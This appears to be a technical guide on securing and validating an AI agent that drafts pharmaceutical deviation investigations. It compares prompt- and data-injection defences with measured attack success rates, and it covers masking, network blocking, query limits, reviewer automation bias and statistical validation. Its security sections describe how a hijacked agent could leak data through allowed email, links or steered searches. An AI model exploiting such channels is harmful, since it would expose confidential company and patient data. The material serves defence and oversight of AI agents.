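CaMeL is also weaker against planted data than against planted instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of planted-data attacks succeeded under CaMeL's normal policies. None succeeded in a stricter mode that also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value determines which step runs next.

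Ma and Schmid ran several defences on the same 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

Ma and Schmid designed SecureClaw and had to adapt Progent and CaMeL to fit the benchmark. They also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which probably exaggerates CaMeL's drawbacks because writing a whole program in advance is hard for a weak model. Fixed policies seem the better first choice for most investigation agents. CaMeL's drawbacks are worth accepting where an agent reads a lot of text from outsiders and follows a predictable sequence of steps.

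### Masking fields

SecureClaw also limits what the model sees. When a tool returns sensitive data, a gateway stores the original and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary. Trusted software replaces the reference with the real value only when it carries out an approved action. In the AgentLeak test, this design cut the share of scenarios with a leak from 93.95% to 3.23%. In a smaller test, switching off the reference numbers brought back leaks through messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacked scenarios.

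An investigation agent rarely needs a patient's name or an exact process setting, so masking should suit it well, but masking can miss sensitive details in free text. SecureClaw's summaries can include up to 512 characters of free text, and the researchers tested them with pairs of records that differed in one sensitive detail. The summaries hid the difference in all 10 pairs where it was a sender's email address, but revealed it in all 12 where it was near the start of a free-text field. An operator's name in a deviation's description would probably appear in the summary too.

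Masking can also hide evidence. SecureClaw gives a masked identifier a new code each time the agent reads a record, so the agent could not tell that the same operator had prepared three failed samples. Keeping one code per person throughout a case would solve this but would also make the person easier to identify.

### Blocking outbound connections

Network rules can stop a hijacked agent from sending data to an outside server, as they did in Alzahrani and Alaskar's test. Those rules also keep the agent from searching the web, so the company has to supply local copies of any regulations and scientific papers it needs. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, that connection has to stay open, and the contract must cover what data the vendor may keep.

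An agent can still leak data through any channel it is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. A malicious prompt can make the agent put sensitive data in a plausible message, and a network rule that allows email will let it through.

Blocking outbound traffic from the agent's server doesn't control what the user's browser loads. The safest approach is to display answers as plain text and have the middleware build links to internal records from their identifiers. Filtering suspicious links is weaker because the filter can be bypassed, as happened in EchoLeak.

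### Query limits and fast revocation

A query limit reduces the size of a leak but doesn't prevent one. If an eQMS holds 40,000 records and the middleware lets an agent read 200 per investigation, a hijacked investigation could expose at most 0.5% of them. The search for earlier tablet failures matched 48 records, so it would fit within this limit. A ten-year review of trends would not, but the middleware could calculate the totals and return only those. The company also needs a daily limit for each user, or someone could split a large extraction into many small investigations.

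Revoking an agent's access limits how long a leak continues. An agent that reads 20 records a minute could read up to 1,200 more after someone notices a problem if its credential lasts an hour, or up to 100 if it lasts five minutes. If the middleware checks a list of blocked agents before each request, a blocked agent's next request fails. The company should be able to block one agent, one user's sessions or every agent that uses a particular model version, and hold any drafts still awaiting review. Blocking a model version can halt many investigations at once, so people need a procedure for continuing them by hand.

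### What read-only access changes

This table assumes that the agent can read systems of record and submit drafts to the middleware, but cannot commit anything.

| Risk | Effect of read-only access | Main remaining defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes or deletes an official record | Removes it, if the account can truly only read | Testing the account's permissions |
| The agent uses a more powerful tool than it needs | Reduces it, because only reading tools remain | Narrow tools and rules on their inputs |
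| Stolen data leaves through a record that outsiders can see | Reduces it, although a draft can still carry the data | Checking who can open each draft |
| Someone steals the agent's credential | Reduces it, because the thief can read but not change records | Query limits and fast revocation |
| Data leaves through an answer, link or outside tool | Leaves it untouched | Blocked connections, plain-text answers and masking |
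| A user learns what their own account would not show | Leaves it untouched | Limits based on the user's permissions, including for saved summaries |
| Text in a record steers the agent's searches | Leaves it untouched | Fixed policies, or CaMeL for predictable tasks |
| A person signs a distorted draft | Leaves it untouched | A reviewer who checks the evidence as well as the draft |

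## Making human review effective

The reviewer is the main protection against a distorted draft. Signing makes the reviewer accountable for the report, but any gain in accuracy depends on what they could see and how well they checked it.

### What a signature is worth

Drapeau compares two workflows. In one, software gathers information, a person decides, and software carries out the decision. In the other, an agent gathers and interprets the information, decides and acts, and a person approves the result. Both have a "human in the loop", but a person who only approves the result has much less control, because the agent has already chosen the evidence and ruled out the alternatives.

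If an agent's draft report cites five past investigations, a reviewer's signature can be good evidence that the report agrees with them, but it is weak evidence that the agent didn't miss other relevant ones.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People can also miss an error even when the evidence is in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An investigator commits an error of commission by accepting a draft that wrongly blames a dilution error, and an error of omission by not noticing that the draft leaves out a suspect lot of filler.

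Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes with approving one acceptable draft after another. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes one regular AI user as saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Some of the best evidence on automation bias comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of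 these cases wrong.

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues was closer to reviewing a draft report. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

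General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked on six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice for a randomly chosen group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Human review can still help. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

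### Checks that could not have found the error

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested what reviewers do when they miss an error. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that those tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

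Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to trust a review.

Most participants did check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required tests, but the checks often couldn't have revealed the defect:

| What happened | Cases |
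|---|---|
| No check beyond the required tests | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A specific check, but of the wrong risk | 5 |
| A check that exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| A specific check that led to a fix | 26 |
| Direct inspection and editing of the code | 2 |

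One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose it.

The tablet investigation allows the same kind of specific check. If the draft suggests a dilution error, the investigator can calculate how large the error must have been, which is more useful than opening the linked dilution record just to confirm that it exists. If the tablets really contain 100% of the labelled amount, the analyst must have diluted the sample about 6% too much to get 94.1%. The investigator can then see whether the recorded weights and volumes allow an error of that size.

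Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Fixing a defect also takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that longer review finds more errors. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice and suspicion of traps may explain part of the gain.

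Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

### How far this applies to quality staff

There appears to be no published experiment in which quality staff review an agent's draft investigations containing known errors. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run computer networks, faces a similar lack of evidence. It classifies research on people and automation from other fields as "transferred evidence", to separate it from tests of the agents themselves. All the experiments above are transferred evidence for a drug maker.

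Quality staff might do better than the people in these studies because they follow written procedures, may spend hours on a case and sign the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Some of the programmers said they checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in these studies. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, and two thirds of the programming tasks began with a defect. But if only 3% of an agent's drafts have a serious error, a reviewer sees about 32 good drafts for each bad one. Checking an investigation can also mean opening three systems, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder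 to verify. It seems unwise to assume a high catch rate until the company has measured one.

### An error that showed only in the trend

Even a careful reviewer may be unable to see a pattern that spans many records. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, described such a case in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026. A European client had built an AI tool that read a description of a deviation, asked a few questions, and proposed a risk class and content for the CAPA. The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable.

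During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the results by site. The tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, though some should have been rated high risk. It had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When a deviation's description lacked words from its training data, such as "sterile", the tool gave a lower rating. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

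This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, and it gives no figures for how many deviations the tool misclassified. The tool also seems to have been a trained classifier rather than an agent built on a general language model. But the mechanism is believable, and an agent whose instructions and examples all came from one plant could plausibly make a similar mistake at another.

The comparison needs enough records to be informative. If 15% of a company's deviations are normally high risk, a site with 10 deviations would have no high-risk ones about 20% of the time by chance (0.85¹⁰). A site with 40 would have none about 0.15% of the time. A packaging site may also have fewer serious events than a sterile one, so an odd trend is a reason to have someone reclassify a sample without seeing the tool's ratings.

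### What draft Annex 22 would require of reviewers

Two clauses in the PIC/S draft of Annex 22 apply when a model informs a person's decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model for that reason. Under clause 3.3, the description of the model's intended use should include the operator's responsibility, and the operator's training and consistent performance should be "monitored like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of this process. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model, this may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output".

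Bhandari takes this to mean that a company may test the model less if it documents and monitors the reviewer more. In Bhandari's experience, most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that people review consistently. Drapeau also concludes that weaker assurance about the model calls for stronger assurance about the reviewer.

The draft excludes language models, so the clauses would not directly govern an investigation agent, although the draft's principles "may be considered" for non-critical uses. The clauses are still a useful guide to what inspectors might ask for, particularly if the final text relaxes the exclusion.

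Relying on a human reviewer instead of a tested model is reasonable only if the company measures how well the reviewer performs. The experiments suggest that a reviewer whose performance hasn't been measured is a poor substitute for a tested model. Training records and a signature on every draft would document the review without showing that it catches errors.

Other clauses would help with cases like Bhandari's. Clause 3.2 suggests dividing the expected inputs into subgroups, for example by site, and clause 10.4 calls for regular monitoring of whether inputs still fit the intended use. Clause 4.3 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau notes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process, so they have nothing to compare a model with. A company could start measuring it by having a second investigator recheck a sample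 of reports that people wrote without AI.

### Errors that remain and the cost of finding them

The number of errors that reach the record is the number of drafts, times the share with a material error, times the share of those errors that reviewers miss. In an invented example, 3% of 400 monthly drafts have a material error, which is 12 drafts. If reviewers catch 75% of these errors, 3 reach the record each month. If they catch 40%, close to the rate in the programming experiment, about 7 do.

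The next table adds assumed review times. Each full-time reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work.

| | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per draft | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Catch rate | 40% | 75% |
| Errors left in the record each month | 7.2 | 3 |
| Review time each month | 100 hours | 300 hours |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Careful review takes 200 more hours and prevents 4.2 more errors, or about 48 hours per error. That is little time to prevent the release of a bad batch, but a lot to prevent a wrong date in a closed case.

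The company could save time by reserving careful review for the riskiest drafts. If 100 of the 400 drafts contain half of the errors, reviewing those carefully and the rest quickly takes 150 hours and leaves 5.1 errors. That is about 24 extra hours per error prevented. However, the company shouldn't choose those drafts by the agent's own severity rating, which in Bhandari's case would have sent the misclassified deviations to quick review. It is safer to choose them by facts that the agent doesn't supply, such as the product and the type of test.

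Better drafts also reduce the need for review. If the company halves the error rate to 1.5%, even the quick review leaves only 3.6 errors. The company therefore has a reason to keep testing the agent thoroughly, even if Annex 22 might allow less testing.

Two agents with similar accuracy can require very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 400 drafts, that would be 157 reviews for the first system and 118 for the second. A GMP process would need a much higher target, but a company choosing between agents should compare how much review each one needs as well as how accurate it is.

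Reviewing AI drafts can use up much of the time they save. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and notes that reviewing the drafts may offset it. An agent that searches ten years of deviations probably saves far more time, but the company should subtract the review hours before claiming a benefit.

### Measures that improve or test a review

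| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer forms a view before seeing the draft | A conclusion the reviewer would not have reached alone | An error the reviewer would also have made |
| Evidence appears beside each claim | A miscopied fact or a claim its source doesn't support | Relevant records that the draft leaves out |
| The company plants known errors | Reviewers who miss those kinds of error | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
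| A second person reviews a sample blind | Unexpected errors, and differences between reviewers | Rare errors outside the sample |
| The company compares results by site and product | Errors that repeat in one group of records | A single serious mistake |
| Each reviewer has a daily limit | Nothing directly, but it protects time and attention | Careless review within the limit |

#### Changing what the reviewer sees

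*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. In the tablet case, the investigator could read the raw data and batch record, then enter a likely cause and severity class before the draft opens. The software would then highlight any disagreement. Doing this for every sentence would cancel most of the agent's benefit, so it makes sense to limit it to the most important conclusions.

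Explanations can make automation bias worse. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. When the agent suggests the dilution as the cause, the interface should therefore show the relevant line of the dilution record beside that suggestion. A fluent paragraph about why the agent suspects the dilution may persuade the reviewer without giving them much to check.

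The programming experiment also suggests replacing "review carefully" on the form with questions that require a specific check, such as which record would disprove the proposed cause and what the investigator found there.

#### Planting errors

Drapeau lists several reviewer skills that a company can test, such as noticing a fabricated reference, an unsupported causal claim or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. The simplest method is to plant errors in copies of closed cases and have reviewers check the copies in a test version of the eQMS. Mixing the copies into the live queue makes the test more realistic, but the middleware must then prevent a planted draft from being committed, even if the reviewer signs it.

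The company needs to plant enough errors to draw a conclusion. If reviewers catch 30 out of 40, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. Five planted errors are far too few to judge one reviewer. Reviewers who expect tests may also look harder than usual. The extra care is useful while it lasts, but it could make the measured rate higher than the rate on ordinary days.

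Planted errors also help a company interpret how often reviewers change drafts. Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2026), in *The Role of Humans in the AI Age*, recommend monitoring the share of AI outputs that people change when they process reports of side effects. They point out that a low share could mean the model suits its task or that reviewers have stopped catching its errors. If reviewers change few drafts but catch most planted errors, the drafts are probably good. If they miss most planted errors, the company has a problem with its review.

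#### Sampling and daily limits

In a blind second review, another investigator works from the source records without seeing the agent's draft or the first reviewer's decision. This can reveal errors that no one would have thought to plant, but a small sample is a weak measure of rare errors. If 3 in every 400 signed reports contain an error, a monthly sample of 20 would include only about two faulty reports a year. The sample should favour high-risk cases, and the company shouldn't treat a month without findings as proof that the reviews work.

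A daily limit should be based on how long a proper review takes. At 45 minutes each, a person with six hours a day for reviewing can handle eight drafts. The company also needs a plan for busy days, such as delaying low-risk cases or bringing in another reviewer, or people will feel pressure to exceed the limit. None of the experiments establishes how many drafts a person can review before their attention drops. The company could look for a drop by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in the day.

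### Whether a second AI reviewer is independent

A second agent could check every draft without getting tired, but Drapeau's doubt about shared models and shared data applies to it. Suppose the human reviewers miss 25% of the 12 monthly errors and the AI reviewer misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, an average of 1.2 errors a month get past both (12 × 0.25 × 0.40). If the AI reviewer misses every error that the people miss, 3 get past both, the same number as with human review alone.

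Some of the programmers asked the coding agent to check its own code, which looked like verification but involved no independent judgement. A different model from another supplier would probably be more independent, as would an AI reviewer that runs its own search and never sees the first agent's conclusion. But if both agents search the same incomplete extract, neither can find a record missing from it.

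An AI reviewer can also object too often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models checking other AI systems' work on compliance tasks. Detailed accounts of how the other system had reached its answer made some of the reviewing models confidently reject correct work, but didn't make the models miss errors. The evidence against each wrong answer was visible in these tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would handle an omission.

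False alarms would add to the reviewers' work. If the AI reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the 388 sound drafts, it raises about 39 false alarms alongside 7 correct ones. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid, so reviewers might start dismissing the correct alarms too.

Before relying on an AI reviewer, a company can test it by giving it and the human reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many only the AI catches. After the Purolea letter, a company should use the AI reviewer in addition to human clearance of GMP documents. It should show the AI's findings only after the person has recorded their own, because "no problems found" is another suggestion a tired reviewer might accept.

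## Validating the arrangement and keeping it valid

Middleware can block every forbidden write, but an agent will sometimes draft a wrong report and a reviewer will sometimes sign it. To validate the whole arrangement, a company therefore needs pass/fail tests for the software and measured error rates for the agent and the people. It also has to repeat some of this work after each change, including a supplier's changes to the model.

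### What the company validates

A company can validate one configuration of the agent for one stated use, along with the software and people around it, but nobody can validate a language model for every task that users might give it.

| Part | What the company has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Middleware | It refuses forbidden requests, commits only what a person signed and logs both | Exact tests, each with one right answer |
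| Interfaces to the eQMS, MES and LIMS | Each value arrives complete, in the right field and with the right version | Exact tests, including lost connections |
| Agent, for a stated use | Its searches and drafts are accurate enough for that use | An error rate from a sample |
| Human procedure | Reviewers catch enough of the remaining errors in the time they have | A catch rate from planted errors |

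### Two guides and their legal standing

A US drug maker's duty to validate comes mainly from Part 11 and section 211.68, which give little detail on how much testing is enough. Two newer documents give more detail, but neither is binding.

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, dated 3 February 2026, replaces a version from September 2025. It covers software, including AI tools, that medical device makers use in production or quality management. Even device makers may use another approach if it meets the regulations. FDA's device and biologics centres prepared the guidance in consultation with its drug centre, so a drug maker can reasonably borrow the method but should not present it as FDA's standard for medicines.

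The method is to establish what each software function is for, judge what could happen if it failed, choose tests to match that risk, and keep a record. FDA asks companies to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones, such as a power cut. It suggests scripted tests for riskier functions, while testers can often explore the others without a step-by-step plan.

The other document is a 290-page guide to AI that the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) published in July 2025 as part of its GAMP series on good automated manufacturing practice. It covers an AI system's whole life cycle and sets out activities for both the regulated company and its suppliers. ISPE's *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* describes it as a best-practice framework that expands on an appendix to GAMP 5, the society's general guide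 to computerised systems. The guide has no legal force, but FDA's software guidance lists GAMP 5 as a resource on testing and validation, so inspectors will probably recognise the approach.

European sites have to follow both Annex 11 and Annex 15, which covers qualification and validation generally. Annex 15 is also being revised, with a first draft due in December 2026 and a final text in April 2028, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*.

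### From intended use to monitoring

1. **State the intended use.** For the tablet case, this might be: "The agent searches quality events at plants A and B and drafts investigation reports on failed tablet assays. An investigator reviews every draft." The statement should also list excluded tasks and unusual inputs, such as scanned attachments.
2. **Assess the risk of each function.** Searching, drafting, committing and logging can fail in different ways, so each needs its own assessment.
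3. **Write requirements that a test could fail.** "The agent is accurate" is too vague. "At most 5% of drafts contain a material error" is testable once the company has defined a material error and how confident it needs to be.
4. **Trace each test to a requirement.** Under the draft revision of Annex 11 from PIC/S, a test that doesn't trace to a requirement or specification would not count towards validation. The company should also look for requirements without a test.
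5. **Release the system.** The draft would allow conditional approval with some problems still open, if a documented assessment shows that they won't affect patients, product quality or data integrity. The release record should list the versions of the model, prompt, tools, search index and middleware rules.
6. **Monitor it.** The company keeps sampling drafts, watches for unfamiliar inputs and periodically checks that the running configuration matches the approved one.

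Risk assessment leaves the most room for argument. In one of FDA's examples, software orders and delivers materials to production. The manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, and high if the software does the checking too. This example would be weak support for a company arguing that an investigator's review similarly lowers the risk of an agent's draft, because comparing a delivery with an order is much easier than noticing that a report omits a relevant investigation.

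FDA's example of data-analysis software is closer to an agent's use. The manufacturer rates the functions that connect to databases as high risk because bad data could hide a quality trend. It rates the reporting functions lower only because nobody intends to use the reports for quality decisions. An agent's search for past failures informs a quality decision, so rating the search as high risk seems safer.

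### Testing the fixed rules

The middleware's permission rules are ordinary code, so the company can test them exhaustively. The company lists every operation that creates, changes, approves or deletes a record, then tries each one with the agent's credential on a test copy. The test passes only if every attempt is refused. If the three systems offer 150 such operations and a record can be open, under review or closed, testing each operation in each state takes 450 calls, which a script can probably send in minutes.

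The script should send the calls both through the middleware and directly to each system, because an agent that got around the middleware would face only the system's own controls. A system may refuse a call only because the request was malformed, so the company should repeat each call with an account that has permission and confirm that it succeeds. It should also compare the database before and after each refused call, in case the system returned an error after making the change.

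If the system accepts even one forbidden write during this test, the company has to correct the rule and run the whole list again. Once the system rejects every write on the list, the company does not need to repeat the test until something changes.

FDA describes a similar script in an example about hosted project-management software. The manufacturer automates its access-control tests so that it can rerun them after changes. In another example, testers try to "break" a training system, for instance by deleting its audit trail.

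A vendor's upgrade can add functions that are missing from the list, so the company should rebuild the list after each upgrade. The company also has to compare the test copy's roles and settings with those in production, because passing the test on the copy offers no protection if someone has since given the production account another role.

### Measuring what varies

An agent can draft the same case well one day and poorly the next, so the company can only estimate how often it fails. Each estimate needs a margin of error.

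#### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a draft must never state that a batch is suitable for release. People read drafts from 300 different cases and find no such statement. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

After 300 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but it has not shown that the rate is zero. A 1% rate would mean about four failures in a month of 400 drafts. When there are no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would need 473 trials in total, with only that one failure, to bring it back to 1%.

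#### Twelve errors in 400 drafts

Now suppose that investigators check 400 drafts against the source records and find a material error in 12, or 3%. The usual textbook margin works poorly for rates this close to zero. The Wilson interval works better:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed rate of 0.03, *n* is 400 and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.0345 ± 0.0172, or about 1.7% to 5.2%.

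Whether this meets a 5% limit depends on how the company wrote the requirement. The observed rate is below 5%, but the top of the interval is above it. If the company needs only an upper bound on the rate, it can use a one-sided 95% bound (*z* = 1.645), which is about 4.7% and would pass. Someone who had seen the results could choose whichever rule gave the answer they preferred. The PIC/S draft of Annex 22 would require a process expert to define the acceptance criteria, and the company to approve them, before testing starts.

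Clause 4.3 of the draft also requires the company to compare this rate with that of the process the agent replaces. Suppose people working without the agent made material errors in 20 of 400 reports, or 5%. The agent's rate is 2 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 points worse to 4.7 points better. The agent is probably better, but these samples don't establish it.

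#### What the figures assume

**The trials are independent.** If the 300 trials were 60 cases run five times each, and the agent always did the same thing on a given case, the company would have only 60 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 4.9%.

The test sample should resemble the agent's future work. If only 40 of the 400 drafts came from a packaging plant and none had an error, the upper bound on that plant's error rate would still be about 7%. PIC/S's draft would require each subgroup in the test data to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. A low error rate on ordinary cases also doesn't show how the agent would handle malicious text.

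The checkers may miss some errors. If they find only three in four, the 12 errors they found suggest that there were about 16, or 4%. The interval doesn't allow for missed errors.

**The system stays the same.** The figures apply to the configuration that the company tested.

The test cases also have to be new to the system. Drapeau points out that companies cannot prove this for language models, because they don't know what text the models learned from. A company's confidential investigations are unlikely to be in that text unless a supplier trains on customers' data, but FDA's published examples may well be. If developers keep adjusting the prompt until the agent passes all 400 cases, the company needs new cases to learn how well the agent works. PIC/S's draft would require a record of when and how many times a company has used its test data.

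#### Combining the agent and the reviewer

The earlier example of 400 monthly drafts used a 3% error rate and a 75% catch rate, which left 3 errors a month in signed reports. Both rates are uncertain. If the error rate is 5.2% and reviewers catch only 60% of errors, about 8 errors a month get through. It is unlikely that both rates are that bad, but a company with only these samples can't rule out well over 3 missed errors a month.

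### Tests that are easy to leave out

A normal demonstration has a working agent, a prompt reviewer and a stable network. The tests in this table remove those conditions.

| Test | How to stage it | Result to require |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised agent | Replace the agent with a script that sends forged names and forbidden requests | The middleware refuses them all and logs the true sender |
| Expired approval | Sign a draft, then hold up the commit until the approval's time limit has passed | The middleware asks for a new signature |
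| Record changed during review | Change a result the draft relies on, then repeat the test by adding a new result | The middleware blocks the commit both times and shows the difference |
| Interrupted commit | Cut the connection before the write, then after the write but before the reply | The eQMS has at most one new record, and dependent work waits until someone has checked it |
| Revoked user | Remove the investigator's access while the agent is searching, then while a draft awaits commit | The next read fails and the draft goes on hold |
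| Restored backup | Restore the eQMS to the previous night's copy after a day of commits | The middleware reports the missing records and does not resend them by itself |

Some of these tests require a decision the company may have avoided. For example, if an investigator signs a report at 11:40 and loses access at 11:41, the company must decide whether a commit delayed until 11:45 should go ahead. Either answer could be reasonable, depending on why the investigator lost access, but the middleware needs a rule to apply.

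After the eQMS is restored from a backup, it may have lost both the new records and its list of used request numbers, so it could accept an old request a second time. The middleware's log would still correctly show that the first commit succeeded. Someone has to compare the two systems before the agent resumes work.

### Which changes require a new assessment

The current version of Annex 11 requires companies to make changes in a controlled way under a defined procedure. *Change Control for Computerised Systems* calls the annex's requirements "rather modest". PIC/S's draft of Annex 22 is more specific. It would require companies to evaluate any change to the model, the system or the process around it, and to fully justify any decision not to retest.

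| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Accuracy, search choices and the form of tool calls can all change | Search recall, a new sample of drafts and the refusal tests |
| New prompt | A correction for one kind of case can harm another | Past cases from every subgroup, then a sample of new drafts |
| New data source or search index | Records go missing or lose their labels | Record counts and search recall |
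| New site | Different products and vocabulary | A sample from that site |
| New permission or tool | The agent can reach more data or alter a record | The risk assessment and the full list of refusal tests |
| Upgrade to the eQMS, MES or LIMS | New functions appear or a field changes its meaning | The interface tests and a rebuilt list of write operations |

A new site needs its own test, even if the only apparent change is more users, because a tool can underrate a site's deviations, as one did at a packaging site.

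To compare two model versions, the company can run both on the same past cases and have investigators read every pair of drafts that reach different conclusions. This quickly reveals new errors, but not errors that both versions make. The comparison should also include the originally validated version. Five prompt changes that each add half a percentage point to the error rate might all look harmless, but together they would raise it from 3% to 5.5%. PIC/S's draft of Annex 11 would require periodic reviews to assess the combined effect of multiple changes and look for unapproved changes.

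### When the supplier changes the model

Many agents use a model that runs on its supplier's servers. With version pinning, the company's software requests one specific version instead of whichever is newest. This normally prevents a new release from replacing the tested model without warning.

Pinning a model's version doesn't make it give the same answer every time. The supplier might also change the filters or other software around the model without changing its version name. The customer usually can't inspect the model to confirm what is running, and the supplier may eventually retire the version. A company can avoid most of these problems by running a model on its own servers and checking the model file's hash, but it then has to maintain the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

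A contract can cover some of the remaining risk. PIC/S's draft would require the contract to state how the supplier releases new versions and whether the customer can test them first. In FDA's example of hosted software, the vendor summarises each automatic update and its test results, and the manufacturer then assesses how the update affects its own use and does any further testing. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) advises companies to review the terms on validation, data integrity and change management in their contracts with AI vendors.

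The supplier's notice period for retiring a model version should be longer than a full retest. If the retest takes ten weeks and the supplier gives 60 days' notice, the company will have to stop using the agent for a while or use an untested model. It should plan to stop and continue the work by hand, as it would after blocking a model version.

A contract can't ensure that the next model will be as accurate on this company's investigations. Under PIC/S's draft, the company also stays fully responsible when it relies on a supplier's testing. FDA accepts that auditing a software vendor may not be feasible, and suggests alternatives such as reviewing its certifications and development practices. These reviews give useful evidence of how the supplier works, but not of whether its model misreads dilution records.

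The company can also watch for unannounced changes by running a fixed set of cases every day. It should compare facts, such as which records the agent selected, because the wording will vary even without a change. With 20 cases, a change that affects 10% of cases has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of them on a given day (1 − 0.9²⁰). A change that affects 1% has only an 18% chance. The daily check detects large changes well, but the monthly sample of drafts is still necessary.

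### A checklist for an existing installation

An assessor with little time can start by choosing one signed report at random and asking staff to trace it back to the agent's searches. This tests the log, the version records and the staff's understanding at once. It is better for the assessor to choose the report, because staff may offer one they have prepared.

| Item | Evidence to request | Sign that it is missing |
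|---|---|---|
| Intended use | An approved statement of the tasks, records, sites and exclusions | People use the agent at a site or for a task that the statement doesn't mention |
| Risk assessment | Separate ratings for searching, drafting, committing and logging | One rating covers the whole system, with "a human reviews it" as the only reason |
| Traceable tests | A table that links each requirement to a completed test | The company has only the vendor's standard test pack |
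| No write access | Results for every write operation, including control calls that succeeded | The evidence is a screenshot of a role or an instruction in the prompt |
| Commit credential | A list of the programs that hold it, and a failed attempt to use it from the agent's server | The agent runs under an investigator's own account |
| Draft accuracy | The definition of an error, the sample, the interval and results by site | Staff quote a percentage but can't give the sample size |
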